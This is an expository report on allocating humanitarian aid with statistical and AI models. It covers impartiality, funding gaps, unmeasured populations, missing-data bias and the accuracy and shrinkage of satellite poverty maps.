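# Specifying objectives for AI-driven humanitarian allocation when the neediest places are least measured

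## How humanitarian aid is allocated and what it is meant to achieve

Humanitarian aid is the food, cash, shelter and medical care that governments, United Nations agencies and charities give to people in wars, disasters and epidemics. The money covers only part of the need, so someone has to choose who gets help first, and some aid organisations now use statistical models to help make that choice. A model might predict hunger in a district from rainfall and food prices, or a family's poverty from a satellite picture of its roof. These models are trained on data from places where people have already measured hunger or poverty, which are often not the places where conditions are worst. A district under siege, for example, tends to have an old survey or none. This makes even a simple goal such as "help the people in greatest need first" hard to write in a form a computer can act on.

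### The principle of impartiality

The principle of impartiality is the nearest thing aid organisations have to an agreed goal. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) coordinates the joint plans of UN agencies and charities. Its official wording of the principle is that aid must be given "on the basis of need alone", with priority for "the most urgent cases of distress" and no distinction by nationality, race, gender, religious belief, class or political opinion (OCHA, 2023). The Red Cross proclaimed the principle in 1965. The UN General Assembly endorsed it in 1991, in resolution 46/182, along with humanity (addressing suffering wherever it occurs) and neutrality (taking no side in a conflict). In 2004 the Assembly added independence from political and military aims.

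In *Impartiality*, DuBois (2024) separates the principle of impartiality into two instructions. Non-discrimination means that who people are must not affect what they get. Proportionality means that aid follows the degree of need, starting with the worst off. DuBois, a consultant who studied how Médecins Sans Frontières and other agencies apply the principle, finds that agencies often respect non-discrimination and neglect proportionality. In South Sudan, for example, aid was concentrated around the sites set up to protect civilians, while people beyond them were more desperate. Proportionality is also much harder to check, because ranking people by need requires some measurement of everyone, including those who got nothing.

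Turning the principle into a formula requires deciding what counts as need. Humanitarian planners define need by place. OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025), the UN's yearly stocktake of crises and appeal for funds, counts people as "in need" if they live in areas that analysts rate 3 or higher on a five-step severity scale. This definition mostly excludes ordinary poverty. More than 1.1 billion people in 109 countries live in acute poverty, most of them in countries with no humanitarian plan. The count also changes with the method. It was lower for 2026 than for 2025, which OCHA attributed to a more focused analysis and the end of several plans that had covered about 50 million people. OCHA did not attribute the drop to any reduction in suffering.

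Different kinds of need are hard to compare. DuBois asks how anyone would rank cholera deaths in Zimbabwe against sexual violence in Myanmar or the destruction of homes in Ukraine. The severity scale is an attempt to do this. It comes from the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF), the method that agencies in a country use together to estimate how many people need help and how badly. But the current version has no mathematical formula for overall severity, according to 2023 slides from the Global Protection Cluster, a network of agencies that work on protecting civilians. Analysts from the different agencies debate the rating until they reach a consensus. Not all groups are assessed on one scale yet, either. *A common approach to understanding needs*, a proposal from the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), calls for a single severity framework to cover refugees and everyone else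 in a crisis. A modeller therefore has no official formula to copy, and anyone who writes one replaces a negotiation with fixed weights that they have to be ready to defend.

The principle gives no guidance about people whose need nobody has measured. The standard hunger scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), runs from phase 1 to phase 5, which is famine or catastrophe. ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025* puts the number of acutely hungry people at 318 million, down from 343 million a year earlier, and attributes the fall mainly to reduced country coverage and missing data. Food security had not improved. Leaving a country out lowers the total as much as finding no hungry people there.

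### The gap between need and money

OCHA launched the 2026 overview in December 2025, after a disastrous year for funding. Donors had by then provided about $12 billion of the $44 billion that the UN and its partners had asked for in 2025, or 28%, according to the NRC. Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, wrote in the foreword to OCHA's overview that funding had dropped below levels last seen in 2016. Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, puts the contraction in aid since 2024 at 25%. (Jeannie Annan is chief research and innovation officer at the International Rescue Committee, or IRC, a large relief charity.)

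OCHA responded by setting a smaller plan within the main one. It aimed to help 135 million of the 239 million people in need, and gave immediate priority to 87 million of those, or 36% of everyone in need, at a cost of $23 billion. The overview for 2027 came out on 7 December 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) reports its main figures.

| | 2026 overview | 2027 overview |
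|---|---|---|
| People in need | 239 million | 234 million |
| People targeted | 135 million | 148 million |
| Share of people in need targeted | 56% | 63% |
| Funds requested | $33 billion | $37 billion |

Some of the rise from 56% to 63% may be progress, but a target only helps if it is funded, and the 2026 appeal was 45% funded when the new one came out. The charity Concern Worldwide objects to the narrowing itself. In Yemen, the agencies working on nutrition cut their target from 7.8 million people to two million and still had less than a tenth of the funding they needed for the smaller number. Concern adds that some people are no longer counted at all. Any measure of the "share of need met" has this weakness, because it improves when planners define need more narrowly.

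Results for 2026 show a similar gap between a healthy-looking number and the goal behind it. Aid organisations reached 95 million people, but 31 million people with severe needs got nothing because of underfunding and lack of access, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026). In mid-October, *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* (Heilprin, 2026) reported that agencies had reached a little over 40 million people under the 87-million priority plan. If the two counts are comparable, many of the 95 million were probably outside the priority group. Reaching 95 million people would be a fairly good result for an agency trying to maximise the number reached, but under impartiality the 31 million left without aid matter more.

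### Who chooses, and with what data

The broadest choice is how to divide aid between crises. Donor governments make most of it when they decide which appeals to fund, and large agencies make some of it when they divide their own budgets. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, plans to assist 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, and to put the most severe hunger first, according to a WFP article on allAfrica (2026). The data at this level are national totals for people in need, severity and cost. Under the 2027 appeal, helping some three million Palestinians would cost $4.6 billion, or about $1,500 a person, compared with an average of $250 across all the plans. Costs and the kind of help people need differ enormously between crises, so a donor cannot tell from the totals alone whether another million dollars would relieve more distress in Gaza or in Sudan.

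Within a country, the UN agencies and charities on the ground decide together how to divide aid among districts, usually with the government involved. For each sector, such as food, water or shelter, they gather indicators by district and turn them into severity ratings. For Yemen's 2023 plan, analysts used eleven indicators per district to rate the severity of shelter needs and estimate how many people had them (*Shelter HNO Analysis Methodological Note 2023*).

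Ratings by area can miss many people who urgently need food. Planners drew the priority plan for 87 million people around geographic areas, and WFP (2026) warned in a paper for its executive board that more than 60% of Haitians in IPC phase 4, one step below catastrophe, live outside the priority areas. The area ratings include other needs besides food, so the two measures can disagree without either being wrong.

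Finally, the organisation that hands out the aid, or the ministry that runs a cash programme, chooses between households. Sometimes need is measured directly, as when a health worker measures a child's arm to check for malnutrition, and sometimes a village committee draws up a list. Many cash programmes use a proxy means test, because surveying every applicant's consumption would take far too long. The test produces a score that predicts a household's consumption from things an interviewer can see or quickly ask about, such as the roof, the livestock and the number of children.

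Errors at wider levels of allocation carry down to narrower ones. If planners pass over a district, no interviewer visits its households, so even a perfect household test cannot select them.

### Where models are in use now

Most of the AI tools that aid agencies describe in public inform staff, who still make the decisions. One example is WFP's HungerMap Live, which launched in January 2020 and tracks food security in more than 90 countries. It has always used AI to estimate hunger in countries without enough data, and a new version in April 2026 added predictions of where hunger will get worse. allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reports that WFP staff used it to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres from Mogadishu, and then provided food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who heads WFP's needs analysis in Somalia, said,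 "We knew it prior."

This is encouraging, but it is a single success reported by the agency that built the tool. The map flagged Burhakaba, and people there turned out to be hungry, but testing how well the map works would also require visiting districts it did not flag. WFP acknowledges that the platform cannot replace assessment on the ground. Because WFP can reach only one in ten of the Somalis in need, a tool that "only informs" may in practice decide which districts get aid, since unflagged districts have to compete with flagged ones for attention.

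The International Rescue Committee (IRC) has more varied projects. Its *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* (2026) counts 20, several of which have nothing to do with choosing recipients. The IRC's Signpost service, for example, answers displaced people's questions. Annan reports that staff tested an AI assistant for Signpost for six months in four countries, and that the pass rate for its answers rose from 52% to 77%. Because about one answer in four still failed, a person checks every response. Staff can test the assistant this way because a moderator can read an answer and judge it, but no one can check a model's assessment of a village that no one has visited.

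Other IRC work comes closer to allocation. One project uses AI and satellite images to look for children missing from censuses so that vaccinators can reach them. Before the first pilots began in Somalia, Annan forecast that it would find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by 25%. Another project, Follow the Forecasts, combines climate forecasts with an analysis of who is vulnerable, and has helped thousands of households before a disaster struck, according to the International Rescue Committee (2026). The IRC has also worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, on targeting aid ahead of floods and droughts. The UN's Disha initiative provides similar information by tracking mass movements of people through anonymised phone data and mapping damaged buildings from satellite images, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026).

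Other tools decide eligibility directly. They give each household or person a score, and a cut-off determines who receives a payment. The proxy means test has worked this way for decades, and some newer programmes compute the score from phone records. A staff member with a misleading map may still hear from a colleague that conditions are bad elsewhere, but a household excluded by the cut-off needs an appeal procedure and has to know that it exists.

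### The terms, in one example

Suppose a government's stated goal is to help its poorest people first. It has ten districts with 10,000 people in each and enough money for two, so its capacity, the share of the population that the budget can serve, is 20%. The districts are the units that the system chooses between. The system will maximise an objective, which the government's analysts define as the number of people below the poverty line in the chosen districts. They estimate this number for each district by multiplying 10,000 by the predicted poverty rate. To predict the rate, they use the share of roofs made of thatch as a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what matters. Survey teams have interviewed families in a sample of villages across eight districts, and these interviews are the ground truth, the measurements against which the analysts train and test the model. The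 other two districts are at war. Families there live in tents, so roofs can't be used to predict poverty, and no survey team has been able to get in. Coverage, the share of units with usable data, is therefore 80%.

Suppose the model gets the poverty rate right in all eight measured districts. The highest two rates are 70% and 60%, so the system chooses those districts and reaches 13,000 poor people, the most possible among the eight. Its test score is perfect. But in the two districts at war, the true rates are 90% and 80%. Aid there would have reached 17,000 poor people, so under the stated goal these districts should have come first. The test results would not reveal the mistake, because all the test data came from the other eight districts, and more surveys there would not reveal it either. The central difficulty in writing an objective for humanitarian aid is that a system can score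 well wherever it can be tested and fail in the places that have no data, which may be where the neediest people are. A real government cannot look up the two missing rates. Heilprin reports that funding cuts are now weakening the information systems that agencies use to work out who needs help most, so the unmeasured area may well be growing.

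## Which people and places go unmeasured

In the example of the ten districts, war kept the survey teams out. Real gaps often have more ordinary causes, such as a ministry running out of money for interviewers or a settlement forming after the last census. The causes also differ by type of data, so hunger monitors may know much about people whom no poverty survey has reached.

### Household surveys

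Household surveys provide most of the ground truth about poverty. Interviewers visit a sample of families and ask in detail what they eat, buy and own, which is slow and expensive. In six out of ten low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey is more than five years old, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*.

Countries in crisis have even less data. OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data runs a website where agencies share their datasets, and its staff check each year whether it has current basic data on 22 crises. *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the site had up-to-date poverty rates for only 14% of the crises, out-of-date rates for 23%, and none for 63%. A team building a poverty model for a crisis will therefore usually have no recent ground truth from the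 place itself.

Even a new survey leaves some people out because of how it is designed. Survey teams normally draw their sample from a list of areas prepared for the last census and interview people who live in ordinary homes. This tends to exclude people in camps, nomads, and anyone in a settlement that grew up after the census. Phone interviews are cheaper, but they favour people who own a phone. *Proxy Coverage of Mobile Phone Surveys in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* found that these people are more often men, literate and better off.

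The best-known loss since 2025 is in the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States funded for four decades. Survey teams asked families about child deaths, vaccination, water and much else. The surveys don't measure consumption, but they record what families own, and researchers often use those records to train models that predict poverty. Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee, counts more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries. For 86 countries, the DHS was the only source for annual estimates of child or adult mortality.

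Early in 2025 the US government cancelled its $236.8 million contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program, halting more than two dozen surveys already under way, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. The programme survives in a smaller form. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF, the company that runs it, a three-year emergency grant to keep the existing data online and complete some of the surveys, and the DHS Program reports that other donors and host countries are paying to finish others. Funding gaps remained in May 2026, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*. Most of the damage will come later, because a survey from 2023 is still fairly useful in 2026, but a country that misses its next round will be relying on very old data by the end of the decade.

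### Social registries

A social registry is a government database of households that might qualify for help. Officials use it to decide who is eligible for cash, food or health insurance, often with a proxy means test. A programme that selects people from a registry will miss anyone who isn't in it, unless officials have made other provision for them.

Most registries are far from complete. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a median coverage of 21% of households, from a 2022 review of low- and middle-income countries. Newer data suggest somewhat higher coverage. In *Global Insights on Social Registries*, Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi (2025) gathered information on 131 countries for the World Bank and found registries in 62 of them, holding records on 1.1 billion people. These registries cover 41% of the population on average. The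 median is lower, at 34%, because a few countries that register nearly everyone pull up the average.

The two medians aren't strictly comparable, because the older one counts households and the newer one counts people. Some of the difference is probably real growth. Belize's registry covered under 1% of households in the older review and 35% of people in the newer data.

Poorer countries have much lower coverage. Among countries with a registry, the median is 13% in low-income countries and 43% in upper-middle-income ones. The 13% figure overstates coverage in low-income countries because it leaves out those with no national registry. Of the 25 low-income countries that Guven and colleagues surveyed, 13 have none, including Sudan, South Sudan and Yemen. If those count as zero, the median for low-income countries is also zero.

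Cost is one reason people go unmeasured. Registering a household costs $9.56 on average, ranging from $0.81 in Laos to $23 in Somalia and $25 in Mauritania. The cost also depends on the method. Mauritania sends interviewers to people's homes, while Senegal sets up temporary registration sites and pays $5.36 per household. The cheaper method presumably misses some of the people who can't travel to a site. Guven and colleagues also mention weak institutions, limited access and a lack of digital systems as reasons.

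Registries also go out of date. Those that depend on mass surveys are updated every 3.7 years on average, and funding problems often delay the updates. A family that lost its animals in last year's drought may still look comfortable in the registry.

Low coverage isn't always a failure. Brazil deliberately keeps its registry to around half the population to focus on the most vulnerable. A registry that holds 40% of the population, including all of the poorest, is more useful for aid than one that holds 80% and misses the bottom fifth. Pakistan's registry held 84% of the population and 90% of the poorest tenth, according to Dawn's *Pakistan leads in social registry coverage* (2024). That may change, because Pakistan has moved from a door-to-door census to registration on demand, which is harder for people who live far from an office or can't use an online form. Officials are considering more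 local outreach for this reason.

### Population counts

Allocation systems also need population figures for each place. Where recent census figures are lacking, modellers use a population grid, a map that divides a country into small squares and estimates the number of residents in each. They usually spread census totals for larger areas over the squares where satellite images show buildings. If census staff skipped a group of villages, the grid's estimate for that area will be too low, however sharp the images are. Scattered rural homes are particularly likely to be missed because they are expensive for census staff to reach and image software can easily overlook them.

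Undercounting people can do as much damage as getting the poverty rate wrong. Suppose a remote district has 14,000 people, of whom 60% are poor, but the population grid shows only 10,000. A system that multiplies population by poverty rate will estimate 6,000 poor people there instead of 8,400. It will rank the district below one with an accurate count of 10,000 people and a poverty rate of 65%. Testing the poverty model would not expose the mistake, because the predicted rate is correct.

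Displacement makes this worse because it can make an accurate count useless within months. The number of crises with up-to-date baseline population figures also fell by 45% in 2025, the steepest fall among the 20 types of data that the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data tracks. This happened because the UN Population Fund no longer had enough staff to process the updates. Up-to-date data on people returning home after displacement fell by 18%, and data on people displaced within their own country fell by 9%.

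### Crisis monitoring

Poverty surveys come years apart, so aid agencies monitor hunger separately, with shorter and more frequent interviews. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and WFP compile the results in an annual report. Analysts selected 65 countries and territories for the 2026 edition, *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026), but 18 had no data on acute hunger that met the technical requirements. This left 47, the fewest in ten years.

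Eight of the 18 cases without usable data are whole countries, among them Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, Venezuela and Cuba. In the other ten, including Türkiye, Iran and Peru, the missing group is displaced people. FAO and WFP attribute the newest gaps to difficulty getting permission to collect or share data, a shortage of funds, and the low priority some authorities give the work. Five of the 18 had usable data a year earlier, when they accounted for more than 27 million acutely hungry people. That is nearly as large as the fall in the report's worldwide total, from 296 million to 266 million. The hungry share of the population that analysts did cover rose slightly, from 22.7% to 22.9%.

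Economists at the World Bank estimate that 44 million (13%) of the 335 million people facing crisis-level hunger in the 65 countries and territories were in the 18 without eligible data. They also write that nearly one in three people in crisis areas were outside official monitoring, but this does not follow from their numbers. It is closer to the 28% of countries and territories without data. The 13% is also uncertain, because the 44 million is an estimate for places where the evidence was inadequate.

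Refugees and other displaced people are especially likely to go unmeasured. FAO and WFP count 85 million forcibly displaced people in 46 of the countries and territories with food crises, but have separate hunger figures for them in only 17. In those 17, displaced people were worse off than residents, so national averages hide some of the most severe hunger. Figures for refugees in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo are missing because of a lack of funding. There are also no 2026 figures for refugees in Chad. The UN refugee agency now registers fewer people and takes longer to register them, so recent arrivals are likely to be missing even from its own lists.

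The places that still have data often have less of it. WFP, whose interviews feed into the IPC hunger ratings, conducted 800,000 in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024. FAO's emergency survey programme fell from about 170,000 household interviews to 118,000. In the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, says that only 18 WFP offices monitored hunger in real time in 2025, compared with 35 in 2022. Teams interviewed households once a year instead of twice, used smaller samples, and stopped visiting some areas that they thought were less vulnerable. All of WFP's data collection costs about $30 million a year and guides billions of dollars in aid.

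Other monitoring systems were also disrupted. FEWS NET, the US-funded famine early warning network, went offline from January to June 2025. In March 2026, only two of the 18 countries that use the Cadre Harmonisé, West and Central Africa's version of the IPC, had newly collected data to support their analysis.

Despite the cuts, the overall figures look surprisingly good. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data rates 68% of the basic data on its 22 crises as available and up to date, down from 74% a year earlier. Another 21% is out of date and 11% is unavailable. Agencies softened the cuts in 2025 by freezing vacancies and delaying lay-offs, but many of those lay-offs have since gone ahead. The UN's refugee and migration agencies began 2026 with about 40% fewer data staff.

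The 68% reflects only whether datasets are on the website and current, so a dataset based on half as many interviews still counts in full. The weakest category, at 46%, combines food security, nutrition and poverty, though it is often quoted as the figure for food security. Poverty rates score very low, which pulls the figure down. Up-to-date data on food security alone became more common in 2025 because the Cadre Harmonisé results came out on time.

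AI can make up for some of the lost interviews. WFP and Google Research can now forecast households' food consumption 30 days ahead with 95% accuracy, according to Bauer. But that accuracy, like the test score in the ten-district example, applies only to places that still have interviewers.

### Whether coverage follows wealth

The poorest places generally have the least registry data, but the same is not true for much of crisis monitoring, as a comparison of some countries on both measures shows.

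| Country | Basic crisis data up to date | Population in social registry |
|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 90% | No registry |
| South Sudan | 85% | No registry |
| Somalia | 75% | 27% |
| Colombia | 75% | 100% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 65% | Under 1% |
| Burkina Faso | 50% | 4% |

Mozambique and South Sudan are among the poorest countries in the world, but their crisis data are better than Colombia's. Afghanistan also scores 85%. Venezuela is much richer than these three countries but has the lowest score of the 22 crises, 47%. Aid agencies collect or fund much of the crisis data, and they go where they see a large emergency. A registry depends far more on the government's budget and staff.

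National income only partly explains how many people registries cover. Rwanda and the Gambia are low-income countries that register almost everyone, while registries in China and Malaysia include about one person in 20. Guven and colleagues warn that comparisons between income groups may mislead, because registries differ in purpose and in how officials update them.

Conflict makes data more expensive to collect and sometimes stops collection altogether. In Sudan, fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place, even though parts of the country were in famine. Lack of funds also forced the UN's migration agency to cancel the contracts of more than 100 interviewers there, which disrupted its displacement data until emergency money arrived. But war also attracts the agencies that collect data, and analysts still gathered enough evidence to confirm famine in parts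 of Sudan and Gaza.

The effect of politics is clearest when outdated data are separated from data that don't exist or that nobody will share. In Burkina Faso 45% of the basic data are out of date but only 5% are unavailable, as one would expect when staff are overstretched. The unavailable share is 37% in Myanmar and Palestine, 32% in Venezuela, 26% in Ethiopia and 20% in Syria, and no other crisis is above 12%. The first four are also the four places whose humanitarian needs data either don't exist or are too sensitive to publish, according to the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data. This is only a rough test, since most of these places also have wars. But Afghanistan, Yemen and Nigeria have had long conflicts too, and none of their basic data are unavailable. Permission and sensitivity therefore probably explain more of the unavailable data than poverty or fighting does.

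Decisions in donor countries also help determine which people and places go unmeasured. The American cuts affected the DHS and FEWS NET in many countries at once, regardless of what those countries' governments wanted.

Within a country, the neediest places can be the best measured. When money ran short in 2025, agencies kept monitoring the most severe areas and dropped others. About half of the large needs assessments by REACH, a group that surveys people in crises, covered only part of the crisis, mainly the worst areas and known gaps in the data. If the best-measured districts are the hungriest, a model trained on them could overestimate hunger elsewhere. The people most at risk of being overlooked are those in districts that were coping when someone last checked. In Somalia, for example, the migration agency covered the whole country in 2024 but expected to collect data in only four or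 five locations in 2026.

### When missing people distort the result

If a survey misses one household in five purely by chance, the measured poverty rate will still be about right. But the survey will underestimate poverty if poor people are more likely to be missed than others.

In a hypothetical population of 100 people, 40 are poor. A survey reaches 60% of the poor, which is 24 people, and 90% of the rest, which is 54. Of the 78 people interviewed, 24 are poor, so the estimated poverty rate is 31% instead of 40%. The estimate is too low despite 78% coverage because 16 of the 22 people missed are poor.

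Whether an analyst can correct for the missing people depends on why they are missing. Suppose distance is the only reason. Interviewers reach everyone in the towns but only half the people in remote villages, where they are as likely to miss a better-off person as a poor one.

| | People | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, in remote villages | 32 | 16 |
| Not poor, in remote villages | 12 | 6 |
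| Poor, in towns | 8 | 8 |
| Not poor, in towns | 48 | 48 |

An analyst who knows how many people live in the villages can count each village interview twice. This gives 32 poor people in the villages and 8 in the towns, for the correct total of 40. Statisticians call such data *missing at random*, meaning that among people who look the same in the recorded data (here, people who live in the same kind of place), the chance of being missed is unrelated to what is being measured. The name is confusing because some people are still more likely to be missed than others.

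Now suppose distance plays no part. In every village and town, interviewers reach 60% of the poor and 90% of the rest, perhaps because poorer people are out working when the interviewers call. The survey again finds 24 poor people among 78. But counting village interviews twice no longer gives the right poverty rate, because the measured rate is too low in both villages and towns. These data are *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance of being missed depends on poverty itself, even among people who look the same in the recorded data. The analyst can't tell from the 78 interviews which of the two situations is real. To find out, someone has to go back and find some of the 22 people who were missed.

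Registration on demand probably creates gaps of the second kind, since the families who never apply may be too poor to make the trip or too isolated to hear about it. Monitoring that concentrates on the most severe areas is easier to correct, at least in principle. Agencies choose those areas using severity ratings they have on file, so an analyst can give extra weight to the few interviews from areas rated less severe. This only works while someone still visits a few of those areas. If the interviewers in the example had skipped the remote villages, they would have found 8 poor people among 56 and put the poverty rate at 14%, and they would have had no village interviews to count twice.

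## How satellite poverty maps are made and where they err

Satellites photograph every village, including the ones that survey interviewers skip. To make a satellite poverty map, researchers train a model on places with both survey data and satellite images, then use it to estimate wealth in places with only images. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that cash programmes in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi have already used such maps to choose areas. The maps usually get the broad pattern of wealth in a country right, but they are much less reliable at identifying the poorest places, which an allocation system needs to find.

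### From survey to map

The ground truth usually comes from the DHS, whose interviewers visit 20 to 30 households in each *cluster*, roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. Researchers combine what each household owns into a wealth index and average it over the cluster. One common version, the International Wealth Index, runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed possessions to 100 for one with all of them, including a car, a television and a flush toilet. Families build up these possessions over years, whereas poverty lines normally refer to consumption, so the model's target is already a proxy for poverty.

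Researchers then match each cluster to a satellite image. To protect privacy, the DHS shifts each cluster's published location by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 kilometres in the countryside, so researchers use a large square of imagery around the published point, typically 6 to 7 kilometres across. The square often includes several villages, which makes it hard for a model to tell a poor village from a richer neighbour. It can also miss the surveyed village, because a village 5 kilometres from its published location lies outside the square.

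Next, software turns each picture into a list of numbers, called *features*, that reflect things such as the density of buildings or the pattern of fields. Aiken and colleagues used 4,000 features from fixed random filters, which need no training. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, built a much larger model called Tempov, which was first trained on three million pairs of pictures without any wealth data. Each pair showed the same place in different seasons of one year, so that the features would reflect lasting things such as roads and buildings rather than the colour of the fields. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) uses ready-made features from AlphaEarth, a Google model.

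Finally, researchers fit a formula that predicts the wealth index from the features. They usually choose the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the prediction and the survey. They can then apply the formula to any square on Earth. Tempov covered the whole of Africa in about three hours.

### Tests in places left out of training

Researchers usually report accuracy as R², which measures what share of the variation in wealth between places the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average wealth for every place scores 0.

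The method began to spread in 2016, when Jean and colleagues trained a model to predict night-time lights, a rough stand-in for wealth, from daytime satellite images. The model learned to recognise features such as roads and urban areas, which explained up to 75% of the variation in local economic conditions across five African countries, according to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field. Consumption was harder to predict than possessions. The best result, in Tanzania, explained 55% of the variation in consumption, and the figure fell to 19% when a model trained in Malawi was applied to Nigeria, according to the Center for Global Development's *Can We Measure Poverty from Outer Space?* (2016). In 2020 Yeh and colleagues extended the approach to 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, and in 2022 Chi and colleagues covered all low- and middle-income countries.

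Newer models lose less accuracy in countries outside their training data. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) includes a test on Yeh's villages. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.87 (0.75 when squared) for new villages in the training countries and 0.83 (0.69 when squared) in ten countries not used for training. Tempov's squared correlation was 0.68 with training data from the country being mapped and still above 0.65 without it.

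However, a squared correlation misses some errors that lower R². If a model overestimates every village by 20 points, R² drops but the squared correlation stays the same. Zheng and colleagues found that Tempov had trouble estimating the absolute level of wealth in unfamiliar countries. A government could still use such a map to rank its own villages, but a donor could not safely use it to compare villages in two countries if one country has no survey.

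A test in Sri Lanka shows that averages can also hide bad failures. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) used satellite data and phone records to rank nearly 14,000 small areas by wealth, and compared the results with a census. They measured what share of the poorest quarter of areas the model also put in its poorest quarter. Random guessing would find 25%. The model found 87% when the test areas were chosen at random, so that most had close neighbours in the training data, and 83% when whole groups of neighbouring areas were left out of training.

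Algama and colleagues then left out one province at a time. The model found 94% of the poorest areas in Western Province, the richest and most urban part of the country, but only 46% in Northern Province, which the civil war badly affected. They suggest infrastructure, livelihoods, conflict and phone coverage as possible reasons but did not test them. The true figures could be somewhat lower, because the software that produced the image features may already have learned from the test areas.

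Northern Province is probably a better guide to a humanitarian crisis than national averages are. Tempov's map covers all of Africa, but its training surveys come from 34 countries, which do not include Sudan, South Sudan or Somalia. The latest training survey from Chad dates from 2014. As in the ten-district example, researchers cannot test the map in a country that has never had a survey.

### Why predictions bunch around the average

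Satellite poverty maps tend to overestimate wealth in poor places and underestimate it in rich ones. Training on squared error causes this shrinkage toward the average, even if the model and the data have no faults.

Suppose 100 villages look the same in satellite images, but half have a wealth index of 10 and half have 30. The model must give them all the same prediction because its inputs are the same. If it predicts 10, the squared error is 0 for half the villages and 400 for the rest, an average of 200. If it predicts 20, the squared error is 100 for every village. Predicting the average, 20, gives the lowest mean squared error, but it overstates the wealth of every poor village by 10 points.

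The general case works the same way. Write Y for a place's true wealth and Ŷ for its predicted wealth. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of Y among all places with the same features. The variation in true wealth then splits into the differences between groups of lookalike places, which the predictions capture, and the differences within those groups, which they miss:

Var(Y) = Var(Ŷ) + Var(Y − Ŷ)

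The predictions therefore vary less than the true values unless the images predict Y perfectly. The share of the variance they capture, Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y), is R². This is also the slope when Ŷ is regressed on Y, because the covariance of Ŷ and Y equals Var(Ŷ). If R² is 0.75, a village that is truly 20 points below average will, on average, be predicted to be 15 points below average.

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe shrinkage with a linear model:

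Ŷ = kY + m + random error

Here k is between 0 and 1, and m is a constant. In data from about 69,000 DHS clusters in 30 African countries, R² was around 0.75 and k averaged 0.79, close to what the derivation predicts.

Suppose k is 0.8 and m is 6. Leaving out the random error, a place with a true wealth of 10 gets a prediction of 14, a place with 20 gets 22, and a place with 60 gets 54. The order is unchanged. For any two places, the difference between the predictions is k times the true difference, and since k is positive, the poorer place always stays poorer. A system that selects the poorest fifth of places will therefore choose the same ones as it would with perfect data, provided that k and m are the same everywhere. (If they differ between regions, rankings can reverse.)

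Shrinkage does cause errors when aid depends on a fixed cut-off. If every place with a wealth below 12 qualifies, the place with a wealth of 10 should get aid, but its predicted wealth of 14 rules it out. Shrinkage also distorts any other objective that depends on how poor a place is, such as paying each district in proportion to its shortfall, because it makes the shortfalls of the poorest places look too small.

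### Correcting shrinkage with and without new surveys

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud wanted to measure the effects of aid projects. If k is 0.8, a project that raises wealth by 5 points will seem to raise it by only 4. They propose two corrections that need no new surveys.

The *linear correction* estimates k and m from surveyed clusters that the model did not train on, then reverses the formula by computing (Ŷ − m) / k. This turns the prediction of 14 back into 10. *Tweedie's correction* lets the adjustment vary along the wealth scale. It shifts each prediction by an amount that depends on how quickly predictions become more or less common around that value, then divides by k.

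One of the two main alternatives, *prediction-powered inference*, corrects the average prediction using a fresh survey of some of the places in the study. If predictions for a district average 40, but are 6 points too high on average in the newly surveyed villages, the corrected average is 34. Ratledge and colleagues (2022) instead changed the training, adding a penalty for whichever fifth of the wealth distribution has the largest average error.

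Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud compared all of these on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. In the table, a slope of 1 means that estimated effects are neither too small nor too large on average.

| Method | What it needs | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Ratledge's penalty | Retraining | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference | New surveys in 10% of places | 0.985 | 0.19 |
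| Linear correction | Existing surveys kept out of training | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | Existing surveys kept out of training | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The gaps were smaller with real data. For aid projects funded by the World Bank and China, the average error was 0.69 points without correction, 0.57 with Tweedie's correction and 0.73 with prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference became more accurate than Tweedie's correction when it used more than 10% of new data. Ratledge's penalty removed nearly all the shrinkage from the predictions themselves, giving a slope of 0.99, but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

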